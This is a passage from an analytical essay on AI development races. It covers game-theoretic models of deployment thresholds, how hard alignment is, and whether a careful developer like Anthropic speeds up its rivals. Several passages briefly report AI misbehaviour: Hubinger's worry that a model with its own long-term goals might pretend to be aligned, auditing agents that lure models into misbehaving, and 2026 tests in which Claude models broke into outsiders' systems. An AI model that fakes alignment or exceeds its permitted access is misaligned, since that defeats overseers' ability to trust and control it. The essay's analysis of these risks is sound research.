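The last term is the saviour premium. The difference in brackets is the safety advantage, so the premium is just the safety advantage multiplied by the cost of a catastrophe. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the value of V at which the player will deploy:

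Deployment threshold: (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

D now has a minus sign in front of it, so for a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival, a worse catastrophe lowers the threshold and the developer deploys sooner. The same formula also covers a developer that thinks it is less safe, a case Tan doesn't discuss. The table gives the thresholds for both, again with a deployment cost of 10 and with chances of alignment of 80% and 70%.

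| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Thinks both are equally safe (80%) | Thinks it is safer (80% against 70%) | Thinks it is less safe (70% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 17.1 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 27.1 |
| 200 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 42.9 |

If a catastrophe would have a small cost, the developer that thinks it is safer than its rival waits to deploy until the technology is worth 10. If the cost is 90, it deploys once the technology is worth 1.25, long before the technology pays for itself. At a cost of 200 the threshold is negative, so the developer would deploy at a loss to keep its rival from going first.

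The last column shows the opposite trend. A developer that accepts it is the less safe one becomes more patient as the stakes rise, because it would rather the other went first. So fear makes both developers hurry only if each thinks it is the safer one, and at most one of them can be right. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for whoever most overrates an action to be the one who takes it.

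In Tan's formula, C races only for the premium because it sees no value in the prize, while K races only for the prize because it sees no difference in safety.

In the formula, D is how bad a catastrophe would be, and its likelihood is a separate term. Suppose a developer becomes equally pessimistic about both sides, lowering its own chance of alignment from 80% to 50% and its rival's from 70% to 40%. With a cost of 20, its threshold rises from 10 to 16, because its safety advantage is the same but the prize has become less likely. Fear about the size of the disaster therefore makes a developer hurry more, provided it thinks it is safer than its rival, but general pessimism about alignment doesn't have the same effect.

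This matters for Tan's prediction that "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents, will do little to slow the race. He thinks they could speed it up if developers conclude that a catastrophe would be worse than they had supposed. But developers could also conclude from an accident that haste is dangerous. If K came to believe that racing adds more than five points of risk, K would slow down and C would follow. I think this conclusion is at least as natural as the first, so Tan's prediction looks too pessimistic.

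### Leading, following and waiting

Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. He leaves out the possibility that neither deploys for another year, which is the top left corner of C and K's table and the outcome C likes best. He defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player has to take its opponent's acceleration as given. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do let both sides hold back, and they find that a severe enough shared danger can make restraint the self-interested choice.

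Tan's own assumptions suggest how much the omission matters. He supposes that the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, following the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where t is time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance is 78% after three years and 86% after four, so an extra year in which nobody deploys lowers the risk by almost nine percentage points. That is worth about 9 to each player if D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, and about 88 if D is 1,000. This benefit of waiting together grows with D and doesn't cancel out, but it is missing from Tan's threshold because he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment.

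Grace made a related point in Time, writing that AI differs from an ordinary arms race in several ways, including how much going slower improves safety. She added that the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can lead to losing.

Tan accepts part of this when he discusses monitoring. He writes that if a developer could be confident its rival was years from deploying, it would go back to asking whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, and D would matter again. The cancellation effect therefore applies to the last stage of a close race, and much less to a company deciding whether to enter one or how fast to go with several years left.

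*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a better comparison for a choice about speed. In its model, a company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, so the danger doesn't slow it enough. With illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead. The chance of getting ahead would then no longer outweigh the shared danger, and the companies would slow to the coordinated pace on their own.

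### Safety that doesn't depend on speed

In Tan's formula, π_self and π_rival are the developer's own estimates, and they stay the same however hard it races. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival therefore keeps that advantage in the formula even when it hurries. If hurrying lowered its chance of alignment from 80% to 70%, the same as its rival's, the premium would vanish, and so would the reason for hurrying. Tan lists the fixed probabilities as a limitation and mentions companion work in which players choose how much to spend on safety.

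Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, include that choice in their model by having companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. They still find something like Tan's suicide region, where companies race once the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. That part of Tan's argument seems fairly robust, since a quite different model produces a similar result. The saviour premium is less secure, because it depends on a gap in safety that the race itself may close.

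### What the winner takes

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which matters a great deal for a developer that wants the prize. In the version where both sides are equally safe, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25, and an equal split removes the incentive to lead. Tan therefore recommends *windfall clauses*, agreements to share the profits of very powerful AI.

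Sharing the prize does much less to deter a developer that is racing out of fear, because it doesn't reduce the risk that developer sees in its rival's AI. Suppose the prize is split equally, and a developer believes it has an 80% chance of achieving alignment while its rival has a 70% chance. If the loss from a catastrophe would exceed 100, the developer still prefers to lead, however little the technology is worth.

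In the model, "winner takes all" also means that only the leader's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the rival deploys its own system anyway, the leader's risk is added to the rival's instead of replacing it. If the leader's system has an 80% chance of being aligned and the rival's has an independent 70% chance, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 44%, compared with 30% if only the rival had deployed. The saviour premium would then have the wrong sign. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can still cause doom, there are cases in which both sides do best to pause whatever the other does.

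A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs a reason to think that coming first will stop the others or make their systems safe. A decisive lead or an alignment method that everyone adopts might do that, but launching a product a few weeks early wouldn't.

### Enmity

An older model produces a race without any disagreement about safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (Shulman had joined in the 2008 exchange between Legg and Yudkowsky. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016.)

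Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI succeeds and doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

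Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of success. If it stays second, the leader has a 40% chance of success, which the second team values at half that of its own. Both options are worth about 0.2 to the second team, so it stays where it is. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it, so the leader settles at 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster.

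In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster would be 80% with an enmity of 1 and zero with an enmity of 0.2 or less.

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculate the average chance of disaster across all possible leads. If two teams have an enmity of 1, and abandoning all safety precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest, the chance is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 67% when every team knows every team's capability, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero without this information and about 42% with it. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance is 80%.

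All the teams in this model agree about how dangerous each AI is, and they take risks because they don't want another team to succeed. C, by contrast, has no enmity and would be delighted if K's AI worked, but races because it expects K's AI to fail.

Enmity and a saviour premium can look the same from the outside, especially at the extreme. A team with an enmity above 1 prefers a disaster to a rival's success, which is the literal meaning of "Better dead than Red", so it would rather build an AI that was certain to fail than see its rival's succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of their analysis. A developer with a large saviour premium may also deploy a system that it thinks is quite likely to end in disaster, but only because it thinks the alternative is more likely to.

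If C learns that K has become much more careful, C can relax. A hostile team has no such reason to relax. In the Armstrong model, its gain from winning is its enmity multiplied by the level of safety, so a rival whose AI is likely to work is more of a threat.

Sharing the prize weakens the motive to race only for teams that want the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add profit-sharing to the Armstrong model and show that it acts like lower enmity. Suppose the winner must give half its prize to good causes, and each team thinks that money going to those causes is only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then acts like one of about 0.28. In the example of the two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. C, which never wanted the prize, would keep racing as long as it thought K was careless.

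The Armstrong model also poses a problem for C. Safety measures slow a team down, so if C is no more capable than its rival, it can win only by being less safe. If C is more capable, it can be safer and still win, but only if the difference in safety is smaller than its lead in capability. Against a careless rival with a safety level of 0.4, for example, a lead of 0.1 allows C a level just under 0.5. C could escape this limit if it were better at safety research and so gave up less speed for the same protection.

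## How hard must alignment be for the argument to hold?

The "better us than them" argument holds only if alignment is hard enough that careless developers would fail but easy enough that careful ones could succeed. If alignment is easy, a careless rival will probably succeed too, and if it is nearly impossible, the careful developer will probably fail as well. In both cases, having the careful developer in front probably wouldn't change the outcome.

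### The middle range

A simple formula illustrates how the safety advantage rises and falls with difficulty, though nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose that building advanced AI involves an average of d potentially fatal mistakes, where d stands for difficulty, and that any uncaught mistake causes a catastrophe. If the mistakes arise independently, a careless developer who catches none of them has an e^(−d) chance of success, while a careful developer who catches half has an e^(−d/2) chance.

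| Difficulty (d) | Careful developer succeeds | Careless developer succeeds | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 |
| 5 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 points | 12 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7 points | 150 |

At a difficulty of 0.1, most projects never encounter a fatal mistake, so care makes little difference. The careful developer's advantage in its chance of success peaks at 25 percentage points, near a difficulty of 1.4. At a difficulty of 10, the careful developer catches five fatal mistakes on average but misses another five, so it is very unlikely to succeed.

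Tan's saviour premium is proportional to the safety advantage, so it follows the same curve. As a developer grows more worried about alignment, its reason to race strengthens until difficulty reaches about 1.4, then weakens.

The ratio in the last column keeps growing, though. A pessimist who thinks the difficulty is 10 also thinks humanity is about 150 times as likely to survive if the pessimist wins as if its rival does. It may still race if it sees no alternative to one of them winning. But winning adds so little to the chance of survival that almost any real alternative would be better. A 1% chance of persuading everyone to stop for good would add more than certain victory. At a difficulty of 1.4, the same 1% chance would add less than one percentage point, while winning would add 25. The harder alignment is, the more the argument depends on its first premise, that someone will build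 advanced AI whatever we do.

The width of the middle range depends on how many mistakes the careful developer catches. If it catches nine in ten, the gap peaks at about 70 points and is still 37 points at a difficulty of 10. If it catches only one in ten, the gap never exceeds 4 points. One developer's methods can therefore solve a problem that is too hard for another's.

Some alignment problems may be hard mainly because they take a long time to solve. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step has to wait for the one before, so that hiring more people wouldn't help. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work can finish only what fits into that lead. CA23, a pseudonymous writer, expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic will have a lead of less than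 a month. If that is right, the plan works only for problems that a rival would skip and that a careful team, building on its earlier research, could finish in a few weeks.

### What Anthropic planned for each case

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic set out what it would do in the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

The company wrote that its own actions would matter much less in the optimistic scenario, because catastrophic failures would be unlikely whatever it did. Its alignment work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner and reduce nearer-term harms, and it might shift to helping policymakers with risks that don't come from misaligned systems.

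In the intermediate scenario, Anthropic's main contribution would be to find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them to others. In the cases it called "medium-easy", it could make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. In "medium-hard" cases, the most promising approach seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing internally.

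In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather as much evidence as possible that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If alignment were very hard but perhaps not hopeless, it might instead call for a halt to AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

Anthropic expected its safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where the formula also gives the largest safety advantage. This is the only scenario in which the plan depends on building AI more carefully than others would. In the pessimistic scenario, the company could help by providing evidence of the danger, but it would gain almost nothing by winning the race.

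### What its staff think now

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic, and that alignment increasingly looked solvable. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaving and another model grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly over six months in 2025, and fairly simple changes to their training had large effects.

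The same audits also weaken the "better us than them" argument. Leike reported that models from OpenAI and Google had improved too, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's best model at the time. If rivals do equally well on the problems developers can already measure, no developer has much of a safety advantage on those problems. The comparison may have changed since. In November 2026, CA23, who is generally critical of Anthropic, wrote that its models were obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.

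Measurable problems are also getting easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. An agent needed only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the target model. Even a careless company could do that, so a careful company's advantage has to come from problems that nobody can yet measure well.

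Researchers have yet to face those problems. Leike says they are doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can still read and understand what their models do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses a scale of difficulty drawn by Hubinger's colleague Chris Olah. Its levels include trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, an open question in computer science. Hubinger thinks removing bad behaviour that people can easily detect is at most as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects Anthropic to manage it. But he thinks alignment as a whole could well be as hard as Apollo, and perhaps close to P versus NP. A problem as hard as Apollo would suit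 the "better us than them" argument, since the moon landings took an enormous effort and succeeded.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources. He gave 5–10% to the possibility that a model becomes misaligned just by learning to predict text, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to the possibility that further training brings out a misaligned character, and developers have since seen this happen in forms that were easy to detect. He gave the highest figure, 20–25%, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering money and power, and a model that had acquired its own long-term goals might pretend to be aligned to protect them. He wrote in November 2025 that developers had hardly encountered this problem yet, because they had done little training of that kind.

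The good results so far therefore come mostly from the easier problems. Alignment may also get harder as models become more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving. If alignment does get harder, a developer could start in the easy range and race through the middle range into the hard one.

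Leike hopes to avoid facing the hardest version of the problem directly. He plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. He reasons that if people could solve the problem, such an AI could too. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that if developers are racing, there may not be enough time for it at the end. By September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026).

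Other people at the company also reject both extremes. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling. Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, said when he joined in November 2025 that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

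### Should an uncertain developer assume the worst?

One objection is that, since nobody knows how hard alignment is, a developer should act as if the worst scenario were true. Anthropic came close to this view in 2023, when it wrote that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed, and that it should therefore assume it "may be" in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary. A company can make that assumption and still continue carefully, whereas acting as if it were definitely in a pessimistic scenario would mean it stopped building very advanced AI.

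Suppose a developer thinks that difficulties of 0.1, 1.4 and 10 are equally likely. Under the formula, the average chance of success is 48% if it wins the race and 38% if its careless rival does. If the rival will certainly build advanced AI unless the developer does so first, the difficulty of 10 barely affects the choice, because both developers would fail in that case. The developer can then reasonably race to improve the chance of success in the other two cases.

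But the developer's own project also has a 52% chance of ending in catastrophe, and almost two-thirds of that comes from the worst case. If everyone could realistically stop, the worst case would be the main reason to do so. The objection is therefore much stronger against a developer that could help bring about a halt than against one that has no influence over its rivals.

Anthropic replies that only work on frontier systems can reveal which scenario we are in. Hubinger's account partly supports this. If the most dangerous problem comes from a kind of training that developers have barely begun, studying older models will not settle how serious the problem is. However, he also thinks researchers can start studying it now with "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned. This still requires fairly capable models, but a developer may be able to learn something about the danger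 before building a system that poses it.

The reply also has a timing problem. If a pessimistic scenario looks like an optimistic one until very late, reassuring results from frontier models are weak evidence about which scenario the developer is in, and the first clear evidence may come from the system that causes the catastrophe.

Even alarming evidence can be hard to interpret. In 2026, Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals, but it later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled this better. If a developer builds frontier models to find out how hard alignment is, it needs to decide beforehand which results would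 make it stop. Otherwise, it can use any result to justify continuing, since even bad results can be taken as a reason to study a larger model.

### Problems beyond a careful developer's reach

Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic should depend largely on how hard alignment is. In his October 2026 assessment, Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but "within the range of what Anthropic’s approaches can solve". If the main things missing are care and competent execution, he thinks the company could succeed, though it would have to fix some of its operations. If the problems are well beyond that range, he thinks the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

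Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe the problems do go well beyond that. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it on the current path. The "anyone" in the title includes careful developers. The two can agree with a cautious developer that its rivals are reckless and still deny that the cautious developer has a safety advantage worth racing for.

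Recent progress on alignment does little to refute people who expect it to be very hard, because their prediction is about systems that people can no longer check. The progress isn't evidence for their view either. Someone who expects alignment to be about as hard as the Apollo program and someone who expects it to be far harder could both have predicted that models would behave well at this stage.

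In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) is less certain about the ethics than about the danger. He says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition, but he thinks a company that does so must also try to change the circumstances.

Yudkowsky's pessimism is also partly about effort. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which said that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Difficulty and lack of effort both lower the chance of success, but a developer can control only its effort. In the formula, a developer facing a difficulty of 10 would raise its chance of success from 0.7% to 37% if it caught nine mistakes in ten instead of five. To answer Yudkowsky and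 Soares, a cautious developer would have to show that its methods can improve that much before it builds the system that needs them.

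## How do rivals respond when a careful developer joins?

A careful developer that joins the race gives its rivals a reason to hurry, because it might beat them. It may also give them a reason to be more careful, if their staff and customers come to expect greater care. Premises 4 and 5 of the "better us than them" argument depend on how these two effects compare.

### A test for joining

Take C and K, the cautious and confident developers from the earlier example, and suppose that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Let r_K be the risk of catastrophe if K builds advanced AI alone. If C joins, the two race, and C wins with probability q. Let r_C' be the risk if C wins the race, and r_K' the risk if K wins it. The total risk with C in the race is:

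q × r_C' + (1 − q) × r_K'

Joining lowers the risk if this total is less than r_K. Rearranging gives the test:

q(r_K' − r_C') > r_K' − r_K

The left side is the danger C removes, which is its safety advantage during the race multiplied by its chance of winning. The right side is the danger C adds by making K hurry.

In the example, the risk is 50% if K builds alone, 60% if K wins a race and 30% if C wins one. K and C are equally likely to win. The left side is 15 percentage points and the right side is 10, so C's arrival cuts the risk from 50% to 45%. If racing added another five points of risk whoever won, both sides would be 15 and the risk would be 50%, the same as if C had stayed out.

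That margin is thin for a developer whose AI is half as dangerous as its rival's, and it is even thinner for a weaker newcomer. If C had the same 30-point safety advantage but only a 10% chance of winning, it would do net harm if it added more than three points to K's risk.

The risk r_K is the hardest number to estimate, because once C has joined, nobody can observe the race without C. It should be the risk at the date when K would have finished without C in the race. If that date is several years later, K would benefit from the safety research done in the meantime. A founder who assumes that both developers would finish on the same day ignores that research and overestimates the benefit of joining.

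If C's example makes K more careful than K would have been alone, the right side of the test is negative, and C lowers the risk by joining even if it has no chance of winning.

### How much faster would everyone go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much AI companies hurry, using illustrative numbers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The risk of catastrophe grows as AI becomes more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain.

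Companies hurry mainly because an early arrival improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. Three level companies have a one-in-three chance each, while a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance. A racing company will accept one more month of delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is the danger that a month of delay removes, N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which companies discount future profits. κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gains. The first term is N times r because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from the other N − 1 companies.

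For three companies, with Gan's numbers, the right side is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, no company could gain on another, and together they would accept the delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%. A racing company will therefore wait only if a month of delay removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require under a common rule.

| Companies | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
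|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

An extra company makes the others race harder because each now takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Gan's model treats all companies as equally safe, but its formulas allow a rough estimate of how a more careful newcomer would affect the risk. If a third company joined two others and kept pace with them, but its own AI added no danger, the risk would be about 60%, compared with 75% with an ordinary third company and 53% with only the original two. In this model, a newcomer can raise the risk even if its own AI is perfectly safe, because its arrival makes the others hurry.

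A newcomer does less harm in a crowded race. In the model, a fifth company doesn't speed up the race, because the first four already spend everything they can on capability. A founder who joins late therefore has a better excuse than one who joins early, at least on speed. But in a version of the model where each company's AI adds its own fixed danger, the total risk rises with every company from the first to the fifth.

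These figures depend heavily on what Gan assumed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk for three racing companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the companies would race at that speed. If a head start mattered half as much, three companies would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it by 21 points instead of 69. If it were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but those cover every way the future might go, and a fast takeoff is probably one of the more dangerous.

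The model's most important assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. If safety knowledge didn't build up during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone. Each company also picks one pace and sticks to it, so the model leaves out any reaction to who is ahead.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of human players raced each other, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The players were volunteers in a simple game, so the result only suggests how companies might behave. But it fits the right side of the entry test, because a newcomer that overtakes K may make K more reckless as well as faster.

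Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, where the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety. In the pattern of restraint they analyse, the firm behind always races, while the leader moves ahead to a chosen distance and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A newcomer that stays behind adds no danger directly, because it doesn't move the frontier. It adds danger when it catches up, because that ends the leader's pause. On this view, the harm a careful company does by joining depends more on when it catches up than on when it was founded.

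### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the field?

The clearest jump in speed came from OpenAI, partly by accident. When Altman announced ChatGPT in November 2022, he called it an early demo and "very much a research release". Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it". A column reprinted in Khaleej Times called its success an "earthshaking surprise" to OpenAI's staff.

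Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but held it back. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said the company worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He reasoned that ChatGPT's release had started the race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He thinks the delay "probably" gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

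This is evidence that a careful company can choose not to speed things up, even when it loses something by doing so. The gain was small, though, because it lasted only until another company did. It may have been smaller than Amodei thinks. Some observers suspect that people at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was and rushed to release ChatGPT as a result, but nobody has shown this.

Gan's model gives a similar result when one company holds back. If one of three racing companies slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

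By one outsider's account, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the competition, and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably ahead when it came out in 2024. This position is coherent because Anthropic based release decisions on the harm a model could do, whatever others had already released, so it could not use a rival's dangerous product to excuse releasing one of its own. But that principle doesn't account for how a harmless product might speed up rivals, which had worried the company in 2022.

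By 2026 that effect was plain. In March, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", Quartz reported. She said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", according to Business Today (2026), and should win back its lead among programmers and businesses. Altman and OpenAI's research chief were deciding which lower-priority projects to drop.

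Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that Google DeepMind also formed a special team under pressure from Anthropic's latest models, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports that Brin regards better coding as a step towards an AI that can improve itself.

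These reports are the best evidence that Anthropic's presence changes what its rivals do, because people inside the rival companies named Anthropic as the reason. They don't show how much AI progress as a whole sped up, since OpenAI was partly moving effort between products, and moving an engineer from video generation to coding doesn't add to the total. The direction of the move matters more, because coding is the skill that lets AI speed up AI research. Anthropic's success therefore drew its rivals towards the work most likely to shorten the time left for safety.

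OpenAI would have faced pressure from Google even without Anthropic. When OpenAI declared an earlier "code red" in December 2025, Fortune (2025) described growing pressure from Google's Gemini models as well as competition from Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called such alerts a normal way to make a company focus.

Anthropic has also advanced the frontier. The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. During the same weeks, Amodei was publicly asking the industry to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms,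 Anthropic was no longer a follower whose speed adds no danger of its own.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of both companies say the progress would have happened anyway. Anyone with enough chips could have found the scaling laws that Anthropic's founders discovered at OpenAI. Amodei pointed out that a couple of other companies could already see in 2022 how powerful chatbots were. The strongest form of this defence holds that an early start was good even if it sped up progress, because chips keep getting cheaper. If developers had begun scaling up their models years later, they would have had much more computing power available, and AI would have gone from weak to dangerous much faster. Starting early gave researchers more time to study systems that were still fairly weak.

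Critics reply that the supply of chips depended on the race. Demand after ChatGPT funded much of the investment in better chips and more factories. If careful developers had held back, there would have been less hardware available for catching up. Critics also doubt that a product like ChatGPT would have appeared when it did without the work on GPT-3 that several of Anthropic's founders led.

Much of this dispute depends on how people expect researchers to solve alignment. Those who think researchers must work on real, nearly current systems will want the dangerous period to be long, and will mind less if it starts early. Those who think researchers need a theory first will want as many years as possible before it starts, and will see GPT-3 and ChatGPT as simply a loss. Anthropic's founders held the first view, so they naturally worried less than their critics about when that period began.

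OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, which counts against the simplest version of "it would have happened anyway". Without ChatGPT, the next chatbot might have arrived some months or a year later. A delay of ten years is hard to believe, given how many people had what they needed to build one. In the entry test, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably raised r_K' by shortening the time available, but nobody can say by how much with much confidence. Their rivals keep declaring emergencies, which is evidence that the amount is above zero.

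### The race to the top

Amodei defends joining the race by arguing that Anthropic makes other developers safer. In his November 2026 essay, he says the "race to the top" is meant to change how rivals behave, and he denies that it means hurrying to finish a safe AI first. He argues that a careful company sets an example of responsible practice, and that "market-like forces" then push the rest of the industry to follow.

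Amodei gives hiring as his main example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei says he asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works without anyone directing it and people therefore underestimate it.

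This mechanism doesn't require K to change its mind about the risk. K wants the best engineers, so if they prefer to work somewhere careful, it has a selfish reason to become more careful.

The race to the top lowers r_K' in the entry test. Suppose the risk if K wins falls from 60% to 50% because C is in the race. The total risk with C in the race is the average of 30% and 50%, or 40%, compared with 45% without this effect and 50% if C had stayed out. If C's influence brought K's risk down to 45%, joining would be worthwhile even if K were certain to win.

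Amodei admits that this influence is strongest for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field, though he says a company further back still has some. So C can't simply choose the race to the top and avoid the other kind of race. C's success leads K's recruits to ask about C's safety practices, but it also leads K's managers to declare a code red.

In Gan's model, companies that become safer respond by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the racing companies would raise the share of their computing power devoted to capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, which helps Amodei's argument, but a careful company that publishes a safety method shouldn't count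 on all of it.

The recruitment story has weaknesses as evidence. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he is judging the success of his own strategy. Job candidates can also reward only what they can see from outside, such as a published policy or a safety team. They can't easily tell whether a company spent an extra month on testing, so K can satisfy them with a policy or a team and skip the extra testing.

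### Who copied what

Publishing a safety framework is the best-known practice that spread after Anthropic adopted it. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025, Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft.

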